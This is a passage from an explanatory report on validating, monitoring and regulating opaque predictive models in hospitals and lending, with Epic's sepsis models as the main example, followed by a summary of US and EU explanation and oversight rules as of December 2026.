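| First version, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7% to 14% |
| Second version, Epic's own tests | 0.83 to 0.86 | Not given |
| Second version, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |

The predictive values for the four systems assume a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, whereas the threshold in the earlier Michigan study caught only 33%. The second version was better than the first at all four systems, and this time the developer's figures were close to the independent ones. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, a group of hospitals in Georgia, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100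 health care organisations were still using the first version, and 95 were using the second.

### What to settle before anyone acts on the output

A hospital should first write down the task, including which patients the model will score, on what equipment, at what threshold, and what staff will do about a flag. London's proposal to limit systems to the tasks researchers have tested them on depends on such a description. Small differences in the task matter. Of the patients whom the second sepsis model flagged at some point in their stay, 13% to 26% developed sepsis. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of the high scores came within four hours of sepsis. The first figure is relevant to deciding whether to watch a flagged patient closely, and the second to deciding whether to treat immediately.

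An algorithm may rely on a factor that nobody can name, and that factor may stop predicting the outcome when conditions change. A written statement of the conditions of use gives some protection, because a new scanner or a new group of patients then counts as a reason to test the algorithm again. However, the statement covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list.

The hospital also needs to know what the model adds to current practice. Wong and colleagues checked this by counting only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate blood test, all signs that they suspected sepsis. The second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The hospital can use this comparison to judge how much it would lose by switching the model off, but not to detect a later failure.

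In a silent run, the model scores current patients and the hospital records the scores without showing them to anyone who treats those patients. This shows whether a factor nobody can name works on the hospital's own patients and equipment. It also keeps the model from influencing the outcomes. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could look correct because it had prompted those orders. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the second version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

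A silent run can be short for sepsis. With the first version, a hospital with 1,000 admissions a month would have flagged about 180 patients in one month, enough to estimate a positive predictive value of 12% to within about five percentage points. A silent run for sudden cardiac death would take far longer, given the earlier calculation of 20,000 patients. In both cases, the results apply only to the hospital as it was during the run.

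A hospital needs a prospective trial to find out whether patients benefit from the model, because a model can predict well in a silent run without improving care. The hospital randomly assigns patients or wards to care with or without the model, then compares outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths. The 2026 study did not examine whether the second sepsis model saves lives. A trial tests the factor, the staff's response and the treatment together, but its result also becomes outdated. The hospital can therefore keep a small, randomly chosen share of patients on care without the model after the trial ends. If the factor stops working, the difference in outcomes between the two groups should shrink. This is ethical only while there is real doubt about whether the model helps, and a change takes longer to detect with a small comparison group.

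Finally, the hospital needs a rule for cases unlike the training data. Epic advises against using the second version's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. That rule is sensible, but it excludes the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at the four systems that began in that first hour without a blood count. The study's AUCs also leave these patients out, so a hospital should ask how often a model gives no usable score as well as how accurate its usable scores are.

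With images and tracings, nobody can list every way in which a case might be unusual. A program can instead compare the network's internal numbers for a new case, h, with their average in the training data, μ:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here Σ describes how much the internal numbers vary and how they vary together. With a single internal number, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If D is above a limit fixed in advance, the system gives no score and the patient receives ordinary care. This check can detect a new scanner that changes an unnamed factor, but only if the scanner also makes the internal numbers unusual.

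### How the data change over time

Two kinds of change can make a working model fail. The distribution of inputs, P(X), can change, or the probability of each outcome given the same inputs, P(Y | X), can change. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, causing false alarms.

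The second kind is harder to notice. Suppose the invented hospital moves the scanner that leaves a mark out of the emergency department and starts assigning patients to scanners at random. The mark still appears on 200 of every 1,000 scans, the model still flags 400 patients, and D does not rise because the images look the same as before. But the mark no longer identifies the sickest patients, and this failure shows only in the outcomes. Deaths among patients with the mark but no scarring fall from 60 to about 22, and the model's positive predictive value falls from 30% to about 21%.

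Because staff cannot tell which changes affect an unnamed factor, the safest policy is to retest the algorithm after any change in equipment, software or the rules for choosing patients. If the hospital replaces a machine, it can record the same 50 patients on the old and new machines and compare their scores. This takes days, and staff don't need to know the patients' outcomes or what the factor is, but it detects only changes in the inputs.

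### How long a failure can go unseen

Monitoring outcomes catches both kinds of change, but it is slow when the outcome is rare. In the Swedish test of the heart-tracing model, 7% of flagged patients died suddenly within a year. Suppose the factor weakens and the true rate falls to 4%. If p₀ is the expected rate and p₁ the new one, the number of flagged patients needed to detect the fall is approximately

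n = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in 20 if nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real fall four times out of five. With 0.07 and 0.04, the numerator is about 0.665 and the denominator 0.03, so n is about 490. In that many patients, the hospital would expect 34 deaths and see about 20.

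The model flagged 2.2% of the Swedish recordings. A hospital that tests 5,000 patients a year would therefore flag about 110.

| True rate falls from 7% to | Flagged patients needed | Years to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4,900 | 45 |
| 5% | 1,170 | 11 |
| 4% | 490 | 4.5 |
| 3% | 260 | 2.4 |

The hospital must then wait another year to learn what happened to the last patients. Checking more often without adjusting the test does not solve the problem. If the hospital runs a separate 5% test on each year's patients, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years, and each test has little power.

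A fall to 4% could also mean that treatment is preventing deaths. If four fifths of the flagged patients received defibrillators, and the devices cut sudden deaths by the 54% that the study estimated, the rate would drop from 7% to about 4% even if the model were as accurate as before. The hospital therefore has to record who received treatment. It can also count the dangerous rhythms that defibrillators detect and store, since those show that a patient was at risk even if the device prevented the death.

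A hospital can detect a drop in performance sooner by tracking a more frequent outcome. Suppose 30% of flagged patients should show a dangerous rhythm on a wearable monitor. If the rate fell in the same proportion, to about 17%, the hospital would need only about 90 flagged patients, or ten months, to detect the drop. Pooling results from ten hospitals would also be faster, but it could hide a failure at one of them.

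The quickest check is to monitor the model's scores. If the share of patients flagged rose from 2.2% to 4%, this hospital could detect the change with about 630 recordings, which it makes in under seven weeks. However, a steady share does not show that the model still works, as the example of the relocated scanner demonstrates. The hospital should decide in advance which results will make it stop using the model, because after years of use it will be tempted to explain a bad result away.

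### What the law requires in December 2026

Lending law generally requires an organisation to name what counted against an applicant, while the law on medical software generally accepts tested performance.

American lenders face the most explicit duty. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* specifies that a low score is not a sufficient reason. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored. For example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" even if its connection with repayment is unclear, but need not explain how or why the factor counted.

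The law therefore requires a lender to name the factors behind a rejection, but not to show that they are causal. A lender may reject someone because of a marker it can describe, even if it cannot explain why the marker matters, but it may not rely on a pattern it cannot describe. The commentary suggests finding the main reasons by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with other applicants' average points. This works for a weighted sum, but an opaque model may have no separate points for each factor. The lender would then have to rely on a post hoc explanation, which could give the wrong reason.

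A lender that uses an opaque model only to approve applicants whom a readable model would reject may still have a duty to give reasons from the opaque model. Under the commentary, if a lender combines a score with human judgement and a person rejects an application with a borderline score, the reasons must come from both steps. By analogy, an applicant whom both models reject might be owed reasons from both.

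The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on giving reasons for refusals, the first specifically about complex algorithms. It withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). The withdrawal did not repeal the regulation. A separate amendment took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it removed the "effects test", which concerned practices that disadvantage a protected group even if the lender does not intend it. None of the three main changes that Cooley lists concerns the notice of reasons, but removing the effects test takes away one protection against a model that responds to traces of race even though nobody designed it to.

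In Europe, the strongest right already in use comes from data protection law. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's highest court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation she could understand and use to challenge the decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must explain which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but describing how different data would have changed the result may be appropriate. If the organisation claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

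A lender can describe how different data would change a result without naming the pattern inside its model. This could satisfy the ruling when the inputs are debts and missed payments. It would be much harder with a photograph, because telling applicants that the model used their face does not explain how their face affected the result.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds a right to an explanation and a duty of human oversight. Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. This right covers most uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and some uses in policing and courts. It generally does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional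 provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and makes no exception for Article 86.

The right in Article 86 may have little effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It also exempts high-risk systems already in use by those dates unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, that exemption covers Article 86 too. Because the exemption depends on design changes, a model could remain exempt even if its unnamed factor stops working after the hospital's patients change.

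Article 14, on human oversight, will apply from the same postponed dates. It will require developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. It does not require anyone to name every factor a system uses. But reviewers can rarely tell when an unnamed factor has caused a model's error, so a stop button and a warning about automation bias would not make their oversight effective.

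The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks about explanation mainly when deciding whether software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images or certain signals. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* adds that exempt software must let clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review, but that the agency has not made clear which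 decisions are time-critical.

A model that finds an unnamed factor in scans would fail both conditions. It would not be banned, but its developer would have to follow the rules for medical devices. Those rules allow the developer to rely on evidence of the model's performance, or of its equivalence to an existing device, without naming what the model responds to.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
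|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B, refusing credit | In force | Name the main factors scored, but not why they matter |
| EU data protection law, automated decisions | In force | Explain which personal data counted and how |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Applies since August 2026, with doubtful effect until December 2027 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Enable people to interpret, override and stop the system |
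| US exemption for decision-support software | In force | Let clinicians review the basis of the recommendation |
| US rules for medical devices | In force | Show performance or equivalence; no named factor needed |

In the United States, a developer can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates to an AI device, under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). If the FDA approves the plan, the developer does not need a new application for each update it covers, as *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains. Such a plan deals with changes to the software, so a hospital that buys a new scanner or starts admitting different patients has to find out for itself whether the model still works.
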